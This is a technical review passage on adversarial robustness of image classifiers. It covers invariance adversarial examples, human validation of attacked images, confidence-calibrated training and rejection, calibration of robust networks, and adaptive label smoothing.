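Even label agreement is the wrong goal if a permitted change can alter the true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed so that people see a different class but the model's prediction stays the same. Robust accuracy counts each of them as a success for the model.

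Their main experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each test digit, an algorithm searched the training digits of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly, and used the closest match to design the perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class. With a perturbation budget of 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, attacks succeeded for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

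That budget is nearly 13 times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10. It allows an attacker to turn black into 40% grey and white into 60% grey, which leaves little contrast. Yet researchers had used it as a benchmark, and one network was proven to have at least 87% accuracy at this budget. On the 100 automated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same answer even for images where the right answer had changed.

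More robust networks did worse on these examples. On images changed within a budget of 0.3 so that people saw a new class, an undefended network predicted that class 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this vulnerability doesn't show up in test accuracy because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, with no examples like theirs. Adding rotated and shifted digits during training reduced but did not remove the vulnerability.

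A better measure of distance is hard to design. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem.

### What people see at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the same problem at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Their best network had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and misclassified 2,629 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images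 were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the image now appeared to show another class. The rest didn't clearly show anything. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. The researchers' extrapolation from many training runs also levelled off near 90%, however large the network and the data set. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

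Three raters from the research team are a very small sample, and the 90% depends on an assumption about images they never rated. The result also comes from attacks on an unusually robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images is probably lower for weaker models. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar but less formal test, in which a lecture audience chose from a short list of classes and agreed with the attacker's target for images perturbed by at most 8/255.

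Another solution is to count only consistent attacks, which Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) define in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* as perturbations that don't change the score determining the true class probabilities. For two classes separated by a flat boundary, a consistent perturbation must run parallel to the true boundary. Suppose the model's boundary is tilted by 30 degrees from the true one, the data follow a bell curve and the budget limits the straight-line distance. Excluding inconsistent attacks then has the same effect on the error as halving the budget, because the sine of 30 degrees is one half.

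If the model's boundary matches the true one exactly, no consistent attack can succeed. The model's usual robust error is still above zero, because some inputs lie within the perturbation budget of the boundary. This is Pang's paradox for the predicted class. The definition of a consistent attack also excludes perturbations that change the true score but not the true class, so the consistent error is a lower bound on the model's error under class-preserving attacks. The usual robust error is an upper bound.

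### Teaching low confidence on perturbed images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed a method (CCAT) that aims for the opposite of distributional agreement. It trains the model to lose confidence as the perturbation grows, so that a threshold on confidence can reject attacked images. The training target is a mixture of the true label $\mathbf{y}$ and an even spread $\mathbf{u}$ over the classes:

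$$\lambda\,\mathbf{y} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{10}.$$

With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 100% on the clean image, 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and almost exactly 10% at half the budget. Half of each training batch is clean images with their ordinary labels. The attack used in training maximises the highest probability of any wrong class, because a low-confidence mistake would be rejected and do no harm.

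Stutz and colleagues designed CCAT because adversarial training requires the right answer within the budget but leaves the output beyond it unconstrained. Networks often stay confident there, and attackers can find adversarial examples just outside the budget. The researchers reasoned that an even spread of probability across the classes is a safer output to extend into unfamiliar regions than a confident answer. In one of their examples, two inputs exactly $\varepsilon$ apart belong to different classes. Adversarial training requires contradictory answers, and the network misclassifies the rarer input. CCAT can classify both correctly because it doesn't require a confident answer on attacked inputs.

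Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images. Both methods could reject low-confidence inputs, using a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The errors under attack include only images that pass the threshold. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Test | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
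|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, none rejected | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Largest pixel change 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Largest pixel change 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Straight-line distance 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of changes 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Ten pixels changed | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT did much better when the attacker used a different distance measure from the one in training. But on CIFAR-10, it did worse against the attack used in training and had almost no advantage when that attack's budget doubled. It was more accurate on clean images in both data sets. When an attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, CCAT rejected every resulting image, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network accepted 75% of them.

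### How an attacker can respond

An attacker who knows about the threshold will look for mistakes made with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues built such attacks. On SVHN, the most successful of 84 runs produced an error of 23.6% for CCAT, and all the runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. CCAT is therefore harder to attack, but it is also harder to evaluate, because even the best single run misses more of its errors.

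Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT against stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and with no penalty for rejecting perturbed images, CCAT's error was 72.3%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On SVHN, CCAT no longer had its earlier advantage, with an error of 54.7% compared with 53.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues used a looser threshold and counted errors over all the test images. They limited only the largest pixel change and did not retest CCAT's gains on the other measures of distance.

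An attacker can also try to make the classifier reject an input. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a speed-limit sign, a human may need to take over. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues made CCAT reject 99.3% of the test images with changes no larger than 0.02. This works because, with a training budget of 0.3, the formula for $\lambda$ already lowers the target for the true class to about 55% at a change of 0.02. CCAT's MNIST error was 16.8% when rejecting a perturbed image never counted as a mistake, and 92.6% when rejecting an image changed by up to 5% of the budget did. Counting those rejections as mistakes raised the error of adversarial training with a threshold only from 8.4% to 8.5%.

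Chen and colleagues propose using label agreement to decide which images to reject. Their method runs a short PGD search around each image, within about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10, and rejects the image if the predicted class changes. When added to TRADES, it lowered the error with free rejection to 42.9%, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold. The method requires an extra attack on every image the system classifies.

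Rejection also has a theoretical limit. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn any model that can reject inputs into one that always answers. When the original model rejects an input, the new model searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the original accepts, and returns the original's answer for that input. If an attacker has moved a clean image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the clean image is within the search range, so the search can find an accepted input. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, so the answer is right if the original model never accepts a mistake within that distance.

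If a model can handle attacks at 8/255 by rejecting some of them, then a classifier exists that is just as robust at 4/255 without rejecting anything. That classifier relies on a search that is far too slow to use, but researchers know of no way to achieve that much robustness by using more computation. Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detection methods and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that exist. Rejection can help, but probably much less than many of its advocates have reported.

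### Which target is closest to the truth?

The human ratings allow a rough comparison of these designs. At 8/255, most attacked CIFAR-10 images still show their original class, even when the attack targets a very robust network. For those images, the predicted class should stay the same, and copying the clean label is a much better approximation than spreading probability evenly across the classes. A CCAT model that answers "cat" with 10% confidence for an easily recognised cat is badly underconfident. Its low confidence is more useful as a warning that someone may have altered the image than as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

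For the roughly 7% of images that no longer show their original class, the label copied from the clean input is wrong and a confident answer is harmful. Low confidence is also better far outside the perturbation budget, where adversarial training gives no guidance. Stutz and colleagues' argument is strongest there, although the later attacks cast doubt on the size of their gains.

Pang and colleagues are right that the ideal probabilities need not stay fixed when the class does. But we don't know how far those probabilities move within 8/255, which is what their constant measures. Estimating it would take many independent ratings of each image before and after an attack, and Bartoldson and colleagues had only four raters. If the ideal probabilities move by just a point or two, training for distributional agreement makes the model's probabilities only slightly less accurate, but if they often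 move by 20 or 30 points, it trains the model to output probabilities that don't reflect real ambiguity.

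## Are adversarially trained classifiers better calibrated than ordinary ones?

On clean images, adversarially trained networks are usually worse calibrated than ordinary ones, because their confidence is too low. Under attack, ordinary networks are worse calibrated, because they get almost everything wrong and often stay very confident. One large audit reported that robust networks are better calibrated on clean images too, but its figure for ordinary networks conflicts with every comparable measurement and with simple arithmetic.

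### Two audits of CIFAR-10 networks

Croce and colleagues measured the ECE of the networks in RobustBench's public collection on clean test images, using 15 equal-width bins. Networks trained against perturbations limited in the infinity norm had an average ECE of 21%, while an ordinary network had 4%. Almost all the robust networks were underconfident. The only overconfident networks were the ordinary one and one trained to push images as far as possible from the decision boundary, instead of to resist perturbations up to a fixed size.

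Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 robust networks from the same leaderboard with an ordinary network of the same architecture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the mean ECE was 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The two audits found similar ECEs for robust networks, but their ECEs for ordinary networks differ by a factor of more than 15.

Given the upper bound on ECE, the second audit's 67-point figure is the one to doubt. Most of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in that audit had about 95% accuracy. If such a network has a mean confidence of 97%, its ECE can't exceed 5 + 3 = 8 points. To reach 67 points, its mean confidence would have to be 38% or lower. Yet Grabinski and colleagues describe these networks as highly confident in all their predictions, right or wrong. Overconfidence alone can't produce the figure either, because it can add no more to the ECE than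 the share of wrong answers, about 5 points here.

The figures for attacked images have a similar problem. The ordinary networks' mean ECE was 0.67 on clean images and 0.68 under PGD, although PGD reduces their accuracy to nearly zero. At zero accuracy, ECE equals mean confidence, so these networks would have had to be about 68% confident on attacked images and less than 40% confident on clean ones.

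It is unclear what produced the 0.67. Grabinski and colleagues define calibration error with an adjustable exponent $p$, where $p=1$ gives the ordinary ECE and larger values give more weight to large gaps. But even with $p=2$, the error for the network with 95% accuracy and 97% confidence could be at most 0.28, because its square can't exceed the ordinary ECE. In the limit of large $p$, the measure becomes the largest gap at any confidence level, which could well be 0.67. But then the robust networks' largest gap would be 0.19, which is hard to reconcile with the average gap of 21% in the other audit.

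A third measurement agrees with Croce and colleagues' result. Emde and colleagues report calibration errors on clean inputs, computed with equal-count bins, for one ordinary and one adversarially trained network on each of two data sets.

| Clean images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues | 4% | 21% (average) |
| CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues | 67% (average) | 19% (average) |
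| CIFAR-10, Emde and colleagues | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| ImageNet, Emde and colleagues | 3.7% | 9.0% |

Without the 67% figure, the evidence is consistent. Robust CIFAR-10 networks have a clean ECE of around 20%, several times that of ordinary networks. Even the second audit found no clear advantage for robust networks on CIFAR-100, where the clean-image averages were 0.31 for ordinary networks and 0.30 for robust ones. In that audit, Grabinski and colleagues also caution that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

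The robust networks' average of 0.19 has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the worst network in RobustBench had an ECE of 70%. This is probably the network that scales its internal features and last-layer weights to a fixed length, which also stands out in the other audit for its low confidence. Its scores are then cosines, which lie between −1 and 1 unless they are multiplied by a constant. Without that constant, confidence can't exceed 45% with ten classes. The ECE of 70% may therefore reflect little more than a missing constant, which temperature scaling can supply.

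### What robust networks' confidence is good for

Grabinski and colleagues' central finding is that robust networks are consistently less confident than ordinary ones when they are wrong. This doesn't depend on the disputed ECE, and it held on clean images, under PGD, under Square Attack and on images with ordinary damage such as noise and blur. It matters wherever a high-confidence mistake does more harm than a low-confidence one. But robust networks are also less confident when they are right, so lower confidence on mistakes doesn't by itself show that their confidence scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

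The AUROC tests that directly, and Grabinski and colleagues give figures for a few networks of two architectures.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On clean images, the ordinary networks' confidence is slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under PGD, their AUROC is 0.09, far below chance. A wrong answer then has higher confidence than a right one about nine times out of ten, so rejecting the least confident predictions would mostly discard correct ones. The robust networks' confidence still separates right from wrong almost perfectly under PGD.

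Part of that separation may come from the attacks. Square Attack stops once the label flips, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary. The top two classes are nearly tied there, so confidence is low. This would also explain why the ordinary networks do so well against Square Attack. An attacker who kept going to raise the network's confidence in the wrong label would be harder to detect, but Grabinski and colleagues did not test an attack designed to do this.

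They also tested whether confidence could reveal an attack, by comparing correct predictions on clean images with wrong ones on attacked images. Confidence revealed PGD attacks on robust networks but not on ordinary ones, while for Square Attack the two kinds of network did almost equally well. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks have overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training. On images with ordinary damage, robust networks generally ranked their answers better, except when the damage changed the colours, as with fog or changes in brightness, contrast and saturation.

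Architecture also seems to matter. A PreActResNet-18 that downsamples its feature maps with a method designed to avoid distortion reached an AUROC of 0.89 on clean images and 0.98 under PGD. A WideResNet with a learned activation function reached 0.90 and 0.98. Both scored higher than the robust networks in the table, but these are comparisons between individual networks with different training recipes, and Grabinski and colleagues call the evidence on activation functions sparse.

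### Why robust networks are underconfident

Cross-entropy is lowest when a network's probabilities match how often each class is correct on its training images. In adversarial training, those images are attacked, so if the network classifies 60% of them correctly, the loss pushes its average confidence towards 60%. Clean test images are easier, and the network's accuracy on them is much higher. But its confidence rises only a little, because it has learned to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images.

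This account also fits the size of the errors. Suppose a robust CIFAR-10 network has 87% clean accuracy and an ECE of 21 points. If it is underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is 66%, between typical robust and clean accuracies. Overfitting can explain why its confidence isn't lower, because that confidence reflects the attacked training images, which the network classifies correctly more often than attacked test images.

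The one overconfident robust network in RobustBench is also consistent with this, though a single network is weak evidence. Its training adapts the size of the perturbation to each image, so the network may train less on attacked images that it can't classify.

Emde and colleagues provide a more direct check. One of their attacks raises the network's confidence in whatever class it already predicts. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ordinary network's calibration error from 3.1% to 5.2% but lowered the adversarially trained network's from 20.7% to 11.9%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it lowered the adversarially trained network's error from 9.0% to 0.9%. Both adversarially trained networks must have been underconfident, because making a network more confident improves its calibration only if its confidence was too low.

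Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, build a training method on a similar idea. They search for small perturbations that expose underconfidence and train on the resulting images, alongside ordinary adversarial examples that expose overconfidence. They note that researchers have rarely addressed underconfidence. That may be because ordinary networks, on which most calibration research began, tend to be overconfident.

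### Agreement, calibration and the accuracy gap

Underconfidence on clean images is partly the price of stable outputs. Let $a$ and $c$ be the accuracy and mean confidence on clean images, and $a'$ and $c'$ the same quantities under attack. ECE is never smaller than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}} \ge a - c, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{attacked}} \ge c' - a'.$$

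Adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; (a - a') - (c - c').$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the attack, and the second is the fall in mean confidence. A network can be calibrated on both clean and perturbed images only if its mean confidence falls by as much as its accuracy.

The accuracy of Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 82.5% on clean inputs to 48.8% under AutoAttack. If its mean confidence is the same in both cases, its calibration errors on clean and attacked inputs add up to at least 33.7 points, the difference between the two accuracies.

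The same limit applies to distributional agreement. An attack can't change the confidence by more than the total variation distance between the clean and attacked outputs, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Averaging over images gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; (a - a') - \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

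where $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the mean KL divergence between the two outputs. For both errors to be zero with an accuracy gap of 33.7 points, the mean divergence must be at least $2 \times 0.337^2$, or about 0.23. TRADES penalises exactly this divergence. At the usual weight of $\beta = 6$, a network that was calibrated on both kinds of image would pay a penalty of at least 1.36 per image on average, which is more than the cross-entropy for giving the true class only 30%. So as long as the accuracy gap is large, training for distributional agreement works against calibration on clean and attacked images together.

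In practice, robust networks keep their confidence fairly stable. Grabinski and colleagues found that Square Attack hardly changed the mean confidence of robust networks, while that of ordinary ones fluctuated heavily. Croce and colleagues searched within 8/255 of each image for the pair of points with the largest change in output relative to the distance between them. Among networks with the same architecture, the ordinary one was the least smooth at every layer. Robust CIFAR-10 networks had a mean ECE of 0.19 on clean images and 0.27 under PGD. These sum to 0.46, which is well above the minimum the inequality requires for most of these networks.

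Ordinary networks do far worse on the combined measure. A network with 95% clean accuracy, no accuracy under attack and a steady confidence of 97% has an ECE of at least 2 points on clean images and 97 on attacked ones. Adversarial training makes the error on attacked images much smaller but increases the error on clean ones. Whether that counts as better calibration depends on how often the network will face attacks. A network can have stable confidence and good calibration on both kinds of image only if its accuracy is about the same on both.

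### What temperature scaling repairs

If robust networks are simply underconfident on clean images, dividing their scores by a temperature below 1 should improve their calibration. Croce and colleagues searched a fine grid of temperatures for the one with the lowest ECE, which greatly reduced the difference in calibration between robust and ordinary networks but did not remove it. They minimised ECE directly instead of the usual cross-entropy, so a poor choice of temperature can't explain the remaining difference. Some robust networks must be underconfident at some confidence levels and not at others, which a single temperature can't correct. Croce and colleagues conclude that calibration deserves attention during robust training as well as afterwards.

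The repair also works only for clean images. Suppose a network outputs (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) on a clean image of the first class and (0.35, 0.50, 0.15) after an attack. A temperature of 0.5 raises its confidence in the right answer on the clean image from 60% to 78%, but also its confidence in the wrong answer on the attacked image from 50% to 63%. Robust networks are typically underconfident on clean images and, once an attack has cut their accuracy, overconfident on attacked ones. A temperature below 1 reduces the underconfidence but worsens the overconfidence. The inequality allows some net gain, because sharpening the outputs also widens the difference between clean and attacked confidence (here from 10 points to 15), but this lowers distributional agreement.

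### Networks robust to 2-norm attacks

The results are less one-sided for networks trained against perturbations with a limited 2-norm, the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Croce and colleagues say in their main text that such networks can be better calibrated than ordinary ones before temperature scaling, but their appendix shows that most were again underconfident and worse calibrated than the ordinary network, both before and after scaling. One had an ECE of 1.4% before scaling, against 3.7% for the ordinary network. Another had an ECE of 1.0% after scaling, against 1.1%, but that difference is too small to mean much.

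A smaller accuracy gap could explain why 2-norm networks sometimes do well. The best one in the audit had 95.7% clean accuracy and 82.3% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5, a gap of about 13 points. The best infinity-norm network had 92.2% and 66.6%, a gap of about 26. If confidence stays stable, the minimum combined calibration error is therefore about half as large for the 2-norm network. The two budgets aren't equally hard to defend against, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of training is better.

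### Unfamiliar images

Wu and colleagues found that a robust CIFAR-10 network had high entropy on images from CIFAR-100, which suggests that its entropy can help identify unfamiliar images. But when Croce and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and photographs of textures, infinity-norm robust networks generally had lower AUROCs than ordinary ones.

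Both findings can be true, because detection depends on the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, and a robust network has low confidence on both. Here is a made-up example in which each network has only two levels of confidence.

| | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 90% at confidence 0.99, the rest at 0.70 | 50% at confidence 0.80, the rest at 0.40 |
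| Unfamiliar images | 40% at confidence 0.99, the rest at 0.70 | 20% at confidence 0.80, the rest at 0.40 |
| Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| AUROC for detection | 0.75 | 0.65 |

As Wu and colleagues observed, the robust network is far less confident about unfamiliar images, but it is worse at detecting them because it gives half of the familiar images the same low confidence. AUROC is the relevant measure for a user who wants to flag unfamiliar inputs. The audit by Croce and colleagues also covers many more networks and two more sets of unfamiliar images, so its result deserves more weight.

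Extra training data improved ordinary networks' detection of unfamiliar images but brought no similar improvement for robust ones. Networks robust to 2-norm attacks detected unfamiliar images about as well as ordinary networks. One of them did better, but its training explicitly rewards low confidence on unfamiliar images, including those an attacker has altered to raise that confidence. Robustness therefore doesn't have to cause poor detection, though good detection seems to need its own training objective.

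### Larger comparisons on ImageNet

Results on ImageNet are less clear than on CIFAR-10, which is a small and easy data set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet models, including 11 pairs in which only one model had adversarial training. The adversarially trained models were slightly worse calibrated on average, with a mean calibration error of 0.0068 compared with 0.0056 for the ordinary models, but the difference was statistically significant only at a threshold that chance alone would pass one time in five.

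These figures can't be read as ECE percentages, because Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of ECE and a second error that averages the gaps over all 1,000 classes. Most classes get a probability near zero on most images, so most of those gaps are tiny and lower the combined score. A score of 0.0068 is compatible with an ordinary ECE of several percentage points.

Hesse and colleagues also reproduced the ImageNet result of Grabinski and colleagues with similar models (a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet-50). The average ECE was 0.27 for the ordinary versions and 0.09 for the robust ones. They concluded that the earlier finding holds for these models but not for a broader set.

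Their figures also suggest that the apparent benefit of adversarial training may come from a single unusual baseline, the ordinary wide network. In another comparison, five ordinary ResNets, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, had an average ECE of only 0.04, or about 0.20 in total. The three ordinary models in the reproduction have a total of about 0.82. If the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are the same in both comparisons, the wide network alone must have an ECE of at least 0.62. A network that is usually right can't be that overconfident, so it would have to be severely underconfident, perhaps because of its training recipe. The robust models' average ECE of 0.09, on the other hand, matches the 9.0% that Emde and colleagues found for their adversarially trained ResNet-50.

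Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. This is limited evidence about adversarial training because few of the models were trained that way. On average, the models kept only about 4% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The correlation therefore mostly compares ordinary models that differ in how quickly they fail under attack, so the 11 matched pairs are more informative.

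### Training for robustness and uncertainty together

Two methods from 2026 try to keep a network's uncertainty meaningful during adversarial training. Both replace the single set of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, which has one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of these numbers, and the sum measures how much evidence the network has. With two classes, $\alpha$ values of (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give probabilities of 80% and 20%, but the second pair represents ten times as much evidence.

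*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes the effect of adversarial training on uncertainty as underexplored and sets up a common benchmark for it. The benchmark tests selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer when its uncertainty is high, on clean, attacked and corrupted images. The paper's method, evidential adversarial training, combines one loss for accuracy and reliable uncertainty with another that makes the logarithms of the $\alpha_k$ agree between clean and attacked images. On the benchmark, it achieved better combinations of robustness and uncertainty than earlier forms of adversarial training.

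This kind of agreement is stricter than distributional agreement, because an attack that divides all the evidence by ten incurs a penalty even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. In that respect, this agreement resembles adversarial logit pairing, so it needs equally careful evaluation.

### Adversarially tuned CLIP

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match, so it can handle classes it was never explicitly trained to recognise. In 24 comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, vision-language models such as CLIP had a mean calibration error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for models with similar image networks and ordinary supervised training.

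Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that attacks can make CLIP more certain while making it less accurate. They saw this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and another strong attack at a budget of only 1/255, and the same trend appeared on other data sets. Ideally, CLIP would become less certain, since an attacked image is harder to classify.

Earlier methods fine-tuned CLIP's image network to bring each attacked image closer to the text for its true class, and some also matched the probabilities on clean and attacked images. Lu and colleagues object that the first approach ignores how similar the image is to the other classes, and that the second discards the overall size of the scores, which carries information about reliability. They turn the similarity $s_k$ between the image and the text for class $k$, which lies between −1 and 1,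 into evidence:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\right).$$

The predicted class is the same as CLIP's, but the probabilities are more even. For example, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give two classes probabilities of 67% and 33%. Fine-tuning then makes the whole Dirichlet distribution match for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on 16 single-label image benchmarks and one multi-label benchmark. They report better-calibrated uncertainty under attack, with competitive robustness and little loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning also restored the expected pattern of greater uncertainty on harder inputs. The tuned model was less certain than the original CLIP even on clean images, much as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are. Ranking inputs by uncertainty in this way helps in deciding which predictions to check, but it doesn't establish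 that the model is calibrated.

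## What does calibration reveal about robustness, and when does it mislead?

Within an ordinary network, the images whose predictions an attacker can change most easily tend to be those on which the network is most overconfident. This pattern compares inputs within one network, so it doesn't mean that a better-calibrated model is more robust. Extreme miscalibration can even make a fragile model look robust, because attacks fail to find mistakes that still exist.

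### Easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues ranked test images by the smallest perturbation, in L2 distance, with which their attack could change the network's prediction, then divided each test set into ten equal groups. They used networks with ordinary training: a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accuracy), a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%). They used the attack only to rank the images, and all the accuracy and calibration figures are for the clean images.

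Accuracy and confidence were both lowest in the most easily attacked group and rose as the groups became harder to attack, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) was generally largest in the easily attacked groups and close to zero in the hardest-to-attack groups. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues suggest may be due to the larger training set and weaker overfitting.

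When each network was trained several times from different random starting points, its predicted probabilities also varied much more between runs for easily attacked images than for images that were harder to attack. This held on all three data sets.

Their explanation is distance to the decision boundary. If a small perturbation can change an image's predicted class, the image lies close to the boundary, where a network's confidence should be low, but ordinary networks are often too confident there. This distance could also explain the variation between runs, since retraining moves the boundary slightly and affects the images nearest to it most.

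However, part of the pattern follows mathematically from the upper bound on ECE, because a group with very high accuracy and confidence cannot have a large calibration error. A stricter test is whether the model misclassifies easily attacked images more often than other images with the same confidence.

### Does ease of attack add anything to confidence?

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) ran that test on three two-class image classifiers after temperature scaling, in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. One classifier was trained to tell cats from dogs on a set with no black cats. For each test image, they measured how much an attack had to change the pixels to flip the label, and fitted a curve of the expected change at each confidence level. They then picked the images furthest below the curve, which were unusually easy to flip for their confidence.

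In the cat-and-dog test, the classifier was wrong on the first 20 images picked for ease of attack about four times as often as its confidence implied, and on the first 50 more than twice as often. On images picked at random, its error rate almost exactly matched its confidence. The classifier was therefore close to calibrated on average, but picking images by ease of attack still found a cluster of overconfident mistakes. Many were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, as one would expect from a classifier trained without any black cats. The excess error shrank as more images were picked, which suggests that only the extreme cases are very informative.

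Harmless changes to an image tell us much less. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the winning class's lead in raw score over the runner-up, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes in all the scores. The label can flip only if the winner's fall and a rival's rise together close the gap, so a flip requires

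$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The clean output already contains the margin, so checking whether a perturbation flips the label can reveal new mistakes only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same margin. Among images with similar margins, how far a prediction moved separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Across 16 convolutional networks, a score that combined stable labels with stable confidence had an average AUROC of 0.819 for finding mistakes on clean images, compared with 0.876 for confidence alone.

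These results are compatible with those of Bennette and colleagues, who searched for the most damaging change and looked only at the 50 most extreme images out of 2,000. Kalita and Singh used fixed, harmless changes and averaged over all the images.

Another model had a final layer trained for only 50 steps. It was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of 25.5%, so it was severely underconfident. Its outputs were nearly as stable as those of the fully trained version, with a consistency score of 0.945 against 0.955, so consistency did not reveal the poor calibration.

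Confidence lost its advantage on attacked images. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks with an attack budget of 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from PGD-attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37 because PGD had made the networks very confident in wrong answers. An attack also designed to produce stable outputs could defeat the consistency score. At 4/255, it lowered the score's AUROC to 0.09 but changed only 6% of the predictions, compared with 98% for plain PGD. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks of this kind.

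### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues used their finding to develop a training method, adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS). It softens the labels of easily attacked images more than those of other images.

The method first attacks an ordinary network of the same architecture to rank the training images and a separate validation set, and divides each into ten groups. (Ranking by confidence wouldn't work, because a network is close to 100% confident on nearly all its training images.) Every training image starts with a one-hot label. After each pass through the training data, the method compares mean confidence with accuracy in each validation group. If the group is overconfident, the true class's target in the matching training group goes down:

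$$t \leftarrow t - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}).$$

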